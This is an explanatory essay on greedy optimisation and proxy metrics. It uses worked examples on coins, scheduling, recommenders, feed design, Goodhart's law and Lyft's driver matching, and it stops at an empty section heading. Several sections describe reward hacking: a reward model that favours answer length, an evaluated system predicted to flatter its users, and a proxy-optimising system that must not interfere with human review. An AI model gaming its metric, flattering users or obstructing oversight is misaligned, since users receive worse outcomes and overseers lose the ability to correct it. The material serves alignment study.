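# Greedy over-optimisation in AI systems, and designing for several objectives or for diversity

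## What greedy optimisation is, and three ways it goes wrong

Greedy optimisation means building a solution one step at a time, choosing the option that scores best at each step and never revising earlier choices. A cashier does this when making change by always handing over the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount still owed. A recommender system, the software that picks what a streaming service shows each user, does it when it fills each slot with the remaining film that has the highest predicted score. The method is fast and easy to build. It finds the best possible answer for some problems, but for others it does badly in ways that are hard to see from the score.

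An *objective* is something people want a system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. For example, a video service may want viewers to feel that they spent their evening well. A *metric* is a measured number used to score options or results, such as minutes watched. A *proxy* is a metric that stands in for an objective nobody can measure directly, so minutes watched can be a proxy for whether the evening was well spent. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains on it reduce the real objective. For example, autoplay that keeps a viewer up until three in the morning increases minutes watched but makes the viewer's next day worse.

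Like the cashier, a *greedy algorithm* takes the best-scoring option at each step and never revises that choice. A *policy* is the rule, often a trained model, that gives the probability of each action or answer. For example, a film service's policy might show a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Developers train a *reward model* on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Given two replies to a letter of complaint, it should give the higher score to the one people preferred.

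Greedy optimisation is different from over-optimisation, since a greedy algorithm can use a good metric, and planning further ahead can make a system over-optimise a bad one more thoroughly. Complaints about "greedy" AI tend to conflate three faults: a short planning horizon, a metric that omits something people value, and a loss of variety. Fixing one often does nothing for the others, so it is useful to examine each separately, in an example small enough to check by hand.

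### A short horizon: making 6 from coins of 1, 3 and 4

Suppose a currency has coins of 1, 3 and 4, and a cashier who owes 6 wants to use as few coins as possible. A greedy cashier hands over a 4 first and must pay the remaining 2 in 1s, using three coins (4+1+1) instead of two (3+3). The metric matches the goal, since both concern the number of coins. The greedy algorithm fails because it chooses the 4, which looks best at the first step, and never reverses a choice, even when it leaves an awkward remainder.

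Real currencies mostly avoid this. *Canonical Coin Systems for Change-Making Problems* (Cai, 2008) calls a set of coins "canonical" if the greedy method gives the fewest coins for every amount. US coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents are canonical. For three coins worth 1, *b* and *c*, where dividing *c* by *b* gives a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, the greedy method fails for some amount exactly when *r* is above 0 and below *b* − *q*. Coins of 1, 3 and 4 fail this test because *q* and *r* are both 1, and 1 is below 3 − 1. The proof also gives an amount at which the greedy method fails, *b* + *c* − 1, which is 6 for these coins.

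A small change to the available options can stop a greedy method from finding the best solution. Without the 5-cent coin, a greedy cashier using US coins pays 30 cents with six coins (a 25 and five 1s) instead of three 10s.

Looking further ahead corrects the errors caused by a short horizon. Dynamic programming, a method that solves every smaller case first and builds on the answers, finds the fewest coins for 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. At 6, it compares three possible first coins. Starting with 4 leaves 2, which takes two more coins; starting with 1 leaves 5, which also takes two; starting with 3 leaves 3, which takes only one, so it starts with 3. This requires more computation than the greedy method. Change-making in general is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case efficiently.

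### A metric with something missing: three jobs on one machine

A workshop has one machine and three jobs. Job A takes 2 hours and is due at hour 9, job B takes 3 hours and is due at hour 8, and job C takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4. If the manager scores schedules by mean completion time, running the shortest jobs first gives the best score. The jobs then finish at hours 2, 5 and 9, for a mean of 5.33 hours, but C is five hours late. Running the jobs in order of due date (C, B, A) finishes them all on time but raises the mean to 6.67 hours.

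Both rules are greedy, and each is optimal for its own metric, so greed alone does not explain why C is late. The unfinished textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) gives short proofs of both results. Shortest-first minimises the sum of the completion times. The first job's length counts towards all three completion times, the second's towards two, and the last's towards only one, so the sum is smallest when the jobs run from shortest to longest. The due-date rule, which J. R. Jackson published in 1955, minimises the worst lateness of any job. If a job runs directly before one that is due earlier, swapping the two never increases the worst lateness, and enough such swaps turn any optimal schedule into due-date order.

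Shortest-first had already found the best schedule by the manager's metric, which did not include lateness, so a better search would not have helped C. Listing all six possible orders shows what the manager is choosing between.

| Order | Finishing hours | Mean completion (hours) | Worst lateness (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 5, 9 | 5.33 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 2, 6, 9 | 5.67 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 3, 5, 9 | 5.67 | 5 |
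| B, C, A | 3, 7, 9 | 6.33 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 4, 6, 9 | 6.33 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 4, 7, 9 | 6.67 | 0 |

Two of the orders are poor choices. B, A, C has the same mean as A, C, B but a worse delay, and the same is true of B, C, A compared with C, A, B. The remaining four form the *Pareto front*, the set of options where improving one objective means worsening another. A manager who could accept a two-hour delay might prefer A, C, B, because its mean is only a third of an hour worse than the best, but neither rule finds that order.

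### Lost variety: ten slots for one viewer

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, discuss a thought experiment from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck. A viewer watches romances 70% of the time and action films the other 30%. A recommender has ten slots to fill and cannot tell which films within a genre this viewer will like. If it ranks films by expected value, every romance scores higher than every action film, so all ten slots go to romance and the viewer finds no action films on the three evenings out of ten when they want one.

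*Entropy* measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, so it can quantify the loss. It is zero when one option is certain and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. The viewer's own habits have an entropy of about 0.88 bits, and the all-romance list has an entropy of zero.

This fault is hard to spot because every individual score is right. Taken alone, a romance is the better choice for each of the ten slots. The mistake is adding up the scores as though the viewer were going to watch all ten films. Peng and colleagues keep the individual scores but count only the best film on the list, since a person can watch one film in an evening. A second romance then helps only if it turns out better than the first, and a tenth adds very little. In their example, the best list is about 70% romance and 30% action, although the score doesn't directly reward variety. That list is calibrated,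 which *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) describes as reproducing the mix in the user's past preferences.

The example assumes that film values follow an exponential distribution, with many middling films and a few very good ones. If a film in the right genre is worth 1 on average, the first romance on the list adds 0.7 to the expected value of the best film, the second adds 0.35, the third 0.23, and the *n*th adds 0.7 divided by *n*. Action films add 0.3, then 0.15, then 0.1. A greedy algorithm takes two romances, then an action film (0.3 beats 0.23), and ends with seven romances and three action films, which is the best ten-film list under this score. Peng and colleagues find that the list moves closer to an even split if film values have a ceiling, and back towards romance if a rare film can be worth far more than the rest.

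This is arguably another case of an incomplete metric, one that leaves out how the items on a list affect one another's value. It still deserves its own name, because someone who checks the scores film by film will find nothing wrong.

### When greedy choice is safe

Greedy choice reached the best score available with both job rules and with the corrected film score. Mathematicians have proved that it always does so for some large classes of problem.

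The standard case is the minimum spanning tree. Imagine connecting a group of towns with as little cable as possible. Take the cheapest link on offer, then the next cheapest, skipping any link that would close a loop, and stop when every town has a connection. The result is always a cheapest network. It works because the loop-free sets of links form a structure that mathematicians call a matroid. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, define a matroid by three conditions on which sets a problem allows:

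- The empty set is allowed.
- Every part of an allowed set is allowed.
- If one allowed set is larger than another, some member of the larger set can join the smaller one and the result is still allowed.

The last condition matters most, since it means that an early choice can never rule out a full-sized solution. When each item has a fixed weight and a set's score is the total weight of its items, greedy choice finds the heaviest allowed set in any matroid, a result that *Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete Optimization* (2019) credits to Jack Edmonds (1971).

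A budget alone can break that last condition. Dutta and colleagues give the example of three items that cost 2, 1 and 1, with 2 to spend. Buying the expensive item leaves no money for either cheap one, even though the two cheap ones would make a larger set. If the expensive item is worth 3 and the cheap ones are worth 2 each, choosing the most valuable item first yields 3, while buying both cheap ones would yield 4. Change-making is a variation on this budget problem, which is why a greedy cashier can hand out more coins than necessary.

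Many useful metrics are not plain totals. A second smoke detector in the same room is worth less than the first. A metric is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns of this kind: adding an item to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, if the set S lies inside the set T and the item *x* is in neither,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T).

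Dutta and colleagues illustrate it with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds its whole disc if no other sensor covers that ground, but only the uncovered part if other discs overlap it. The film list scored by its best film behaves the same way.

Choosing the best *k* items under such a metric is NP-hard, but greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63%, if the metric is also monotone (an extra item never lowers the score) and gives the empty set a score of zero. At any step, adding all *k* items of the best set would close the gap between the greedy set's score and the best score. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those items separately total at least as much, so at least one item would close 1/*k* of the gap or more. The greedy algorithm picks an item at least as good. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is therefore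 at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best score, a fraction that never exceeds 1/e. With three items it is 8/27, so the greedy set scores at least 70% of the best.

*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in general unless P = NP. This worst-case guarantee rises as the overlap between items shrinks, and reaches 100% when items do not overlap. Constraints can lower it. For a submodular metric under a general matroid constraint, plain greedy choice guarantees only one half. A designer also cannot assume that a metric has diminishing returns because it resembles one that does. Dutta and colleagues report that, of two closely related measures of how well a set of sensors tracks a moving system, the log-determinant of the information matrix is submodular but the steady-state error covariance is not.

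These guarantees apply only to the metric, so a recommender could maximise watch time and still leave viewers regretting that they stayed up to watch.

### The general case against a single metric

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that this gap between metric and objective is built into how people build AI systems. Training adjusts a neural network to reduce a cost function, so a measure is the target from the start. Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) therefore applies especially strongly.

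Their evidence is a series of cases. Researchers looking for the items in medical records that best predict a stroke found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among them. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, so the model had largely learned to identify people who see doctors often. When England set waiting-time targets for emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free up staff. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 US states gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. The bank Wells Fargo used the number of products sold to each customer to measure long-term relationships, and its staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

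The Wells Fargo case is short-sighted in a different way from the cashier with the coins. The cashier's metric was sound, but the procedure for choosing coins looked only one step ahead. Wells Fargo's metric was itself short-term, so better planning would only have helped the bank score higher on it.

Thomas and Uminsky also note that companies collect clicks and viewing time on sites they have designed to be hard to leave, so these metrics are weak evidence of what people would choose in a healthier setting.

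These cases show that metrics can fail badly and in several ways, but not how often, because the paper collects failures and does not count the metrics that worked. In several of the cases, hospital managers and bank staff manipulated the numbers and no algorithm was involved. Extending the lesson to AI depends on the argument that machines optimise harder than people do, which is plausible but which these cases do not test. The paper's advice is moderate. It recommends using several metrics without combining them into one score, gathering accounts from users alongside the numbers, and giving a say to the people whom the system affects most. It cites the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria.

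Kloumann and Tygert (2020) go further in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, arguing that no single number should be the sole objective of a sophisticated algorithm that deals with people. Two of their many reasons seem strong. First, Pareto fronts usually contain many points, and choosing among them is the question of fairness that the number was supposed to settle. In the workshop, four schedules remain, and arithmetic alone can't determine which to choose. Second, preferences can run in a circle. Someone who judges universities on several criteria may prefer Princeton to Stanford on most of them, Stanford to Yale on most, and Yale to Princeton on most. No score can reproduce these preferences, because Princeton's score would have to be higher than itself.

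Other arguments on the list are weaker. One is that people and societies get stuck at local optima when much better options are nearby. This is a problem with short-sighted search, and it would arise even with a perfect objective. Another is that people's choices between gambles break the rules of expected-value reasoning. A designer can learn something about users from this, but not what the system should maximise. Kloumann and Tygert also concede that one number may be enough for a simple task, such as steering a robot vacuum cleaner.

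They suggest setting boundaries instead, as the law does, and reacting quickly when something goes wrong. In the workshop, the manager could rule out any schedule that finishes a job more than an hour late, then choose the one with the lowest mean from those left (C, A, B). A boundary is often easier to agree on than a formula, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and people who disagree about the objective may well disagree about that too.

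Anyone designing or judging such a system can start by working out what the metric leaves out, since tuning can't fix a gap that nobody has noticed. The next step is to look for places where step-by-step choices lead to worse results later, as choosing the 4 did for the cashier. A feed that ranks items by engagement (clicks, watch time, likes and similar recorded behaviour) needs a separate check. The designer then has to decide whether one score can stand for several objectives, choose how to combine them, and limit how hard the system optimises the result. The designer also has to protect variety in what a recommender shows, in search, in trained models and across organisations. The last step is to test whether the redesign worked.

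## Working out what a metric leaves out

A team can look for gaps in a metric in four steps:

1. List everything people value in the result, including things nobody measures.
2. Mark which items on the list the metric covers.
3. Find the resource that the covered and uncovered items share, such as time, money or space on a screen.
4. Ask how far each uncovered item can fall before something stops it.

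In the workshop with three jobs, the list has two items, fast completion and punctuality, but the manager's metric covers only the first. Both depend on machine time. No order makes any job more than five hours late, so the manager can decide in advance whether that delay is tolerable.

A feed is harder to check, because some items on the list have no obvious lower limit.

| What people value | In the metric? | Shared resource | How low can it fall? |
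|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | Yes | Users' attention, screen space | |
| Engagement quality | Yes | Users' attention, screen space | |
| Diversity of content | No | Users' attention, screen space | To one kind of item |
| Community well-being | No | Users' attention, screen space | No clear limit |

Writing the list is the hardest step, because whatever a team forgets when it designs the metric, it can easily forget again when it checks it. Thomas and Uminsky's advice to collect accounts from users is especially useful here.

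### Why the uncovered items lose out

The four attributes in the table come from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), which studies what happens when a system optimises an incomplete metric. Its model describes the world by *L* attributes, each a number that people would like to be higher. When any attribute rises, so do total value, U, and the use of a limited resource, C, which must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system gradually moves the world towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

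Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose diversity were still above its floor. The system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase ad revenue. That would raise the proxy score, so the state wouldn't be final. Diversity falls even though the score doesn't penalise it, because it shares a resource with ad revenue, which the score rewards.

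An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be high or the attribute may matter little. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any level of value *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. The other condition is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor.

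The proof extends the argument about diversity. Among all feasible states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can raise the proxy score further by reducing an attribute the proxy omits and increasing one it includes. The new state must therefore be worth less than *u*. A system that keeps raising the proxy score eventually reaches only states worth less than *u*, whichever optimisation method it uses.

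A small example shows how much the floor matters. Suppose a viewer divides the night between watching and sleeping, and the metric counts only hours watched. The first hour of watching adds 1 to the viewer's welfare, and each later hour adds half as much as the one before. The first hour of lost sleep subtracts 0.5, and each later hour subtracts twice as much as the one before. The viewer is 0.5 better off after one hour, breaks even after two, and is 1.75 worse off after three. If the service switches itself off after two hours, it sets a floor on sleep, and maximising the metric can do no net harm. Without that floor, a fourth hour brings the loss to about 5.6, and each further hour does more harm than the last.

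### A feed that improves before it gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose total value is the sum of the four attributes in the table. They cap the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100 to represent limited attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

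In their example the feed starts with high diversity and well-being. The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but total value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. A team that ran a trial during the first stage would have seen both improve and might have concluded that the metric was safe.

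The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, the value gained from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it. This is ∂U/∂s divided by ∂C/∂s, where *s* is the level of the attribute, and here it equals 1/(2*s*). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity only 0.07, so moving attention from diversity to revenue increases total value. At (5, 5, 5, 5) every sensitivity is 0.1 and no small trade helps. Beyond that point, the same trade reduces total value. Sensitivity falls whenever an attribute has diminishing returns or a rising cost, and these conditions are common enough to make the theorem worrying.

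The example is milder than the theorem because squares increase on both sides of zero. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system stops at zero. The total falls no further than 14.1, and whether that counts as a loss depends on where the feed started. A feed that started at (1, 1, 9.9, 0), with a total of 11.9, would end up better off, although still well short of 20.

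### When an incomplete metric does no harm

Suppose a company has two warehouses and rewards a manager for the number of boxes in the first, so the manager moves every box there from the second. The company loses nothing if a box takes up the same space and is worth the same in either warehouse, and moving it costs nothing. In the model, shifting resources between attributes likewise leaves the total unchanged when value and cost are both linear and equal across attributes. For example, if the feed's four attributes had to add up to at most 20, the system could move from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (10, 10, 0, 0) and the total would stay at 20.

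It matters that boxes are worth the same in both warehouses, just as it matters that value rises in a straight line with the number of boxes. If boxes were worth twice as much in the second warehouse, pursuing the metric would do harm from the first box moved. If they were worth twice as much in the first, every box moved would help. An incomplete metric can also be safe because the missing item shares no resource with the covered ones, or because the lowest level the missing item can fall to is acceptable. Someone defending a metric should be able to say which of these applies.

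### Complete lists with the wrong exchange rates

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth criticises the model partly because it considers only proxies that omit something. A proxy can also respond to everything people value, but in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues show that this kind of proxy can fail too, if it trades off the things people value at the wrong rates.

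Their example is a system that runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Some scoring rules that reward both still lead the system to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. Their theorem says that when the possible outcomes are bounded, optimising a proxy that covers every attribute can reduce value to a given level exactly when some point on the Pareto front has that value or less. Optimising such a proxy at least leads to the Pareto front, so it doesn't waste resources, but it may lead to a point there that nobody wanted.

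As a mild case, suppose people value 2*a* + *b*, the proxy is *a* + 2*b*, and *a*² + *b*² can be at most 100. The highest achievable value is about 22.4, but maximising the proxy gives a value of about 17.9, a fifth less. A designer checking a metric therefore needs to look at how much of one item can replace another without changing the score, as well as which items the metric includes.

Checking a sample of cases can miss this sort of error. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. A scoring system matches people's judgements on three settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide, so it selects the crash. With ten switches and 1,024 settings, a system could be wrong about only one setting and still select it. As Cross and colleagues point out, these examples prove that bad proxies exist but don't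 estimate how often training produces one.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) offer a way to rank the qualities most at risk before deployment. They assume that an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among qualities such as accuracy and politeness, guided partly by its evaluation and partly by what its designer really wants. Their *distortion index* for a quality is the weight that drives the system's behaviour divided by the weight the designer would give it. If λ is the evaluation's share of the influence, a measured quality with true weight *w* and evaluation weight *r* has an index of λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ). An unmeasured quality has an index of 1 − λ.

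Suppose λ is 0.5, and an evaluation gives accuracy half its true weight and user satisfaction twice its true weight. Accuracy then has an index of 0.75, satisfaction 1.5, and any unmeasured quality 0.5. These values predict that the system will flatter its users, neglect accuracy somewhat and neglect unmeasured qualities most. Wang and Huang treat any index above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but with a fixed budget only the relative sizes of the indices matter, since a quality at 1.1 can still lose effort to one at 10. The index also requires an estimate of the true weights, and it can only rank qualities that someone has listed.

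The list of what matters gets longer when a system uses tools, because people may care how each pair of tools works together. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Wang and Huang conclude that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters unless spending on it grows as fast as the number of pairs. It is therefore worth redoing the list whenever a system gains a tool, though a few uncovered items can matter more than many.

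### Goodhart's law and its four forms

A metric can stop working under optimisation pressure for reasons other than an omission. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, doesn't distinguish between several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of them.

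*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is the true quality plus a random error, choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. When quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread, a film that scores 4 points above average is likely to be only about 2 points better than average. This happens with any inexact metric. It needn't cause much harm, since in this example the film with the highest score is still the most likely to be the best.

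In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form that applies depends on how common very large errors in the metric are. A designer should therefore look closely at the highest-scoring options, because a metric's largest errors can occur there even when its average error is small.

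*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation moves a system into conditions where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it did before. An instrument that measures wind accurately in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Anyone who uses those readings to predict damage will then underestimate it in the worst storms. The feed in the table has a similar problem, since revenue and total value rise together only over the first part of the range.

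*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises a metric without raising whatever made it a good sign of the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length in language models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better. A reward model can therefore learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

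*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people or systems with goals of their own. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Wells Fargo's staff similarly met sales targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

These forms call for different checks. More accurate measurement reduces noise but doesn't stop people from gaming the metric, as the cobra breeders did. Adding a missing item to the metric won't help if longer answers only look more informative. One failure may take several of these forms.

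### How rarely one reward can safely replace another

A simpler metric would avoid these problems if it never conflicted with the real objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a metric exists. It studies reward functions, which are rules that score what a system does in each situation. A pair of reward functions is *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the score on one function and lowers it on the other.

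Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot and the owner never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If it rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Omitting rooms from the proxy is safe here as long as their combined worth is no more than that of any single room it includes.

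Even the safe two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank every policy identically, in which case the proxy is no simplification, or if one of them gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless as a proxy.

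The proof is short when a system can flip a weighted coin at the start to choose a policy and then stick to it. If two reward functions never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. For any third policy, each reward function has some chance of playing the best policy, and otherwise the worst, that makes the coin flip as good as the third policy. If those two chances differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat the third policy under one reward function and lose to it under the other. The chances must therefore match for every policy, so the two functions rank all policies alike.

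Restricting attention to a finite set of policies helps, though restricting it to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't. Skalse and colleagues find that for any finite set, some useful proxy is safe without being identical to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that this result fails if the policies differ along only one line when measured by how often each takes each action. The theorem doesn't identify the safe proxy, but a finite set makes checking possible. For example, twelve policies make 66 pairs, which people could compare directly.

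Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. A robot learning to wash dishes won't find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give that outcome a low score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what a designer wants to know. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, under this definition, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system already in use. Hacking then occurs if the policy with the best proxy score does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. By that last comparison, the feed fails if it starts with a total of 16 and passes if it starts with 11.9.

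### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to use an incomplete proxy safely. One is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the covered attributes correctly. In the feed, this means holding diversity and well-being at 7 each. Their squares use up 98 of the 100 units. The other 2 are already split in the best way between revenue and engagement quality, so the feed stays at 16.

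The remedy also requires the system to hold constant many things that nobody has listed or can measure well. Researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

The other remedy is to update the proxy over time. At regular intervals a person checks the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. These reviews aren't enough by themselves, because in the worst case the system destroys a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first one. The only guaranteed protection against this is never to turn the system on. The model therefore also assumes that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces a missing attribute only when doing so frees a resource that can be used to raise the proxy.

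With an efficient system, the person should put the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy and review the choice before the system has moved far. At (1, 1, 7, 7), those attributes are revenue and engagement quality, so the person was right to start with the original proxy but should have changed it when the system reached (5, 5, 5, 5).

This method can also stall early. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes and the feed is at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), with a total of about 17.5. The first three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no choice of two is guaranteed to help. Combining the remedies solves this. The person puts one of the most sensitive attributes and the least sensitive one in the proxy and holds the others fixed. Trading the first attribute against the fourth gives (6.4, 3, 3, 6.4), and two more similar trades reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell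 prove that repeating such trades leads to the best possible state if returns never increase and costs never fall as an attribute grows.

The combined method needs a person who can see every attribute and judge its sensitivity. That includes community well-being, which the designers left out because it was so hard to measure. The method also needs reviews that keep up with the system, and a system that doesn't interfere with them. A team that retrains its feed every day but surveys users every three months makes about 90 updates between surveys. It could survey more often or retrain less often, and retraining less often may be cheaper.

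## Finding where step-by-step choices cost more later

Even a complete metric can give poor results if a system optimises it one step at a time, as in the example of the cashier and the coins. In practice, each choice may use up free drivers, compatible kidney donors or hours on a machine. The loss is then harder to see because nobody knows who will need these resources next.

A team can use a log of past requests to measure how much was lost by choosing step by step. It works out the best choices someone could have made knowing the whole log, then compares the total value of those choices with what the step-by-step choices achieved. Researchers call the difference *regret*. It is the most that planning ahead could have gained, since a real planner would not have known the whole log in advance.

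### The nearest driver at Lyft

A simple way to run a ride-hailing service is to send each rider the nearest free driver. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can increase total pickup time. At 6:00, Rider 1 requests a car. Driver A is three minutes away and Driver B is two, so the service sends B. At 6:01, Rider 2 requests a car, five minutes from B and ten from A. Only A is free, so the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 would have taken 8 minutes, because one extra minute on the first pickup would have saved five on the second.

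These losses can build on each other. When few drivers are free, the nearest one may be far away. Drivers then spend longer reaching each rider, which leaves fewer of them free and makes the next pickups even longer, a spiral known as the wild goose chase. For example, a driver whose trips last 15 minutes can serve three riders an hour if pickups take 5 minutes, but only two if pickups take 15. The city then loses a third of its capacity with the same number of drivers working.

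Lyft reduces the loss by matching in batches. Every few seconds it collects all the waiting riders and free drivers and chooses the whole set of matches together. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the score for matching rider *i* with driver *j*, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the system makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. The system then maximises

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

with at most one driver for each rider and one rider for each driver. This is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian method (Kuhn, 1955) solves exactly. With scores that favour short pickups, it would find the 8-minute solution if both riders were in the same batch.

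But Rider 2 requested a ride a minute after Rider 1, and Lyft's batches last only seconds. A longer window would catch more of these pairs, but riders would wait longer to be matched with a driver, and some might look for another way to travel. Batching alone is also still greedy, because it handles one batch at a time instead of one rider at a time and doesn't account for what happens after the ride.

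### Putting a value on where a driver ends up

The end of a ride matters because the driver will next be free there. Lyft's newer algorithm estimates how much a free driver at each place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225. The score for a match is the fare plus the change in this value:

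*w* = *r* + (1 − *p*)(γ^*d* V(destination) − V(current place))

Here *r* is the expected fare, *p* is the chance of a cancellation, *d* is the length of the trip, and γ is a number that discounts later earnings.

Suppose a driver's current position is worth $100. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, a $25 ride to a quiet suburb, where the driver's position would be worth $80, scores 5. A $15 ride to an airport that is short of drivers, where the position would be worth $105, scores 20, so the algorithm prefers the cheaper ride. It still picks the best-scoring set of matches every few seconds, but the score now includes an estimate of future earnings.

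The system updates these values as it runs. After each match, the value of the starting point moves a small way towards the fare plus the value of the destination. If it moves a tenth of the way, the airport ride raises the value of the driver's starting point from $100 to $102. The value falls when a driver sits idle. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, the estimates rose above the previous week's, and a few days later they were close to the previous week's again.

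### Testing a change that affects everyone

Lyft used a *switchback test*, which turns the new algorithm on and off for a whole region at a time. An ordinary A/B test, which gives the new version to half the users, would have been misleading. The new algorithm would have spread drivers better around the city, which would also have helped the riders it didn't match.

Azagirre and colleagues describe a simplified version with one-hour periods. The analysts randomly choose which of two algorithms runs at midnight on Monday, and the other runs at 1 a.m. They choose again at 2 a.m., and so on every two hours through the week. The following week they reverse every choice, so that over the two weeks each algorithm runs once in every hour of the week. They discard data from just before and just after each switch.

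Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new algorithm was switched on, so Lyft needed periods of more than four hours, which meant fewer periods each week and a longer test. Shorter periods would probably have understated the gain, because each period under the old algorithm would have started with drivers the new one had just positioned.

Lyft tested the new algorithm in all its cities in 2021. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and adopted the algorithm everywhere. The percentages come from a randomised comparison, so they deserve more confidence than the revenue figure, which also depends on Lyft's internal models. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper worked at Lyft.

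### DiDi's smaller gains

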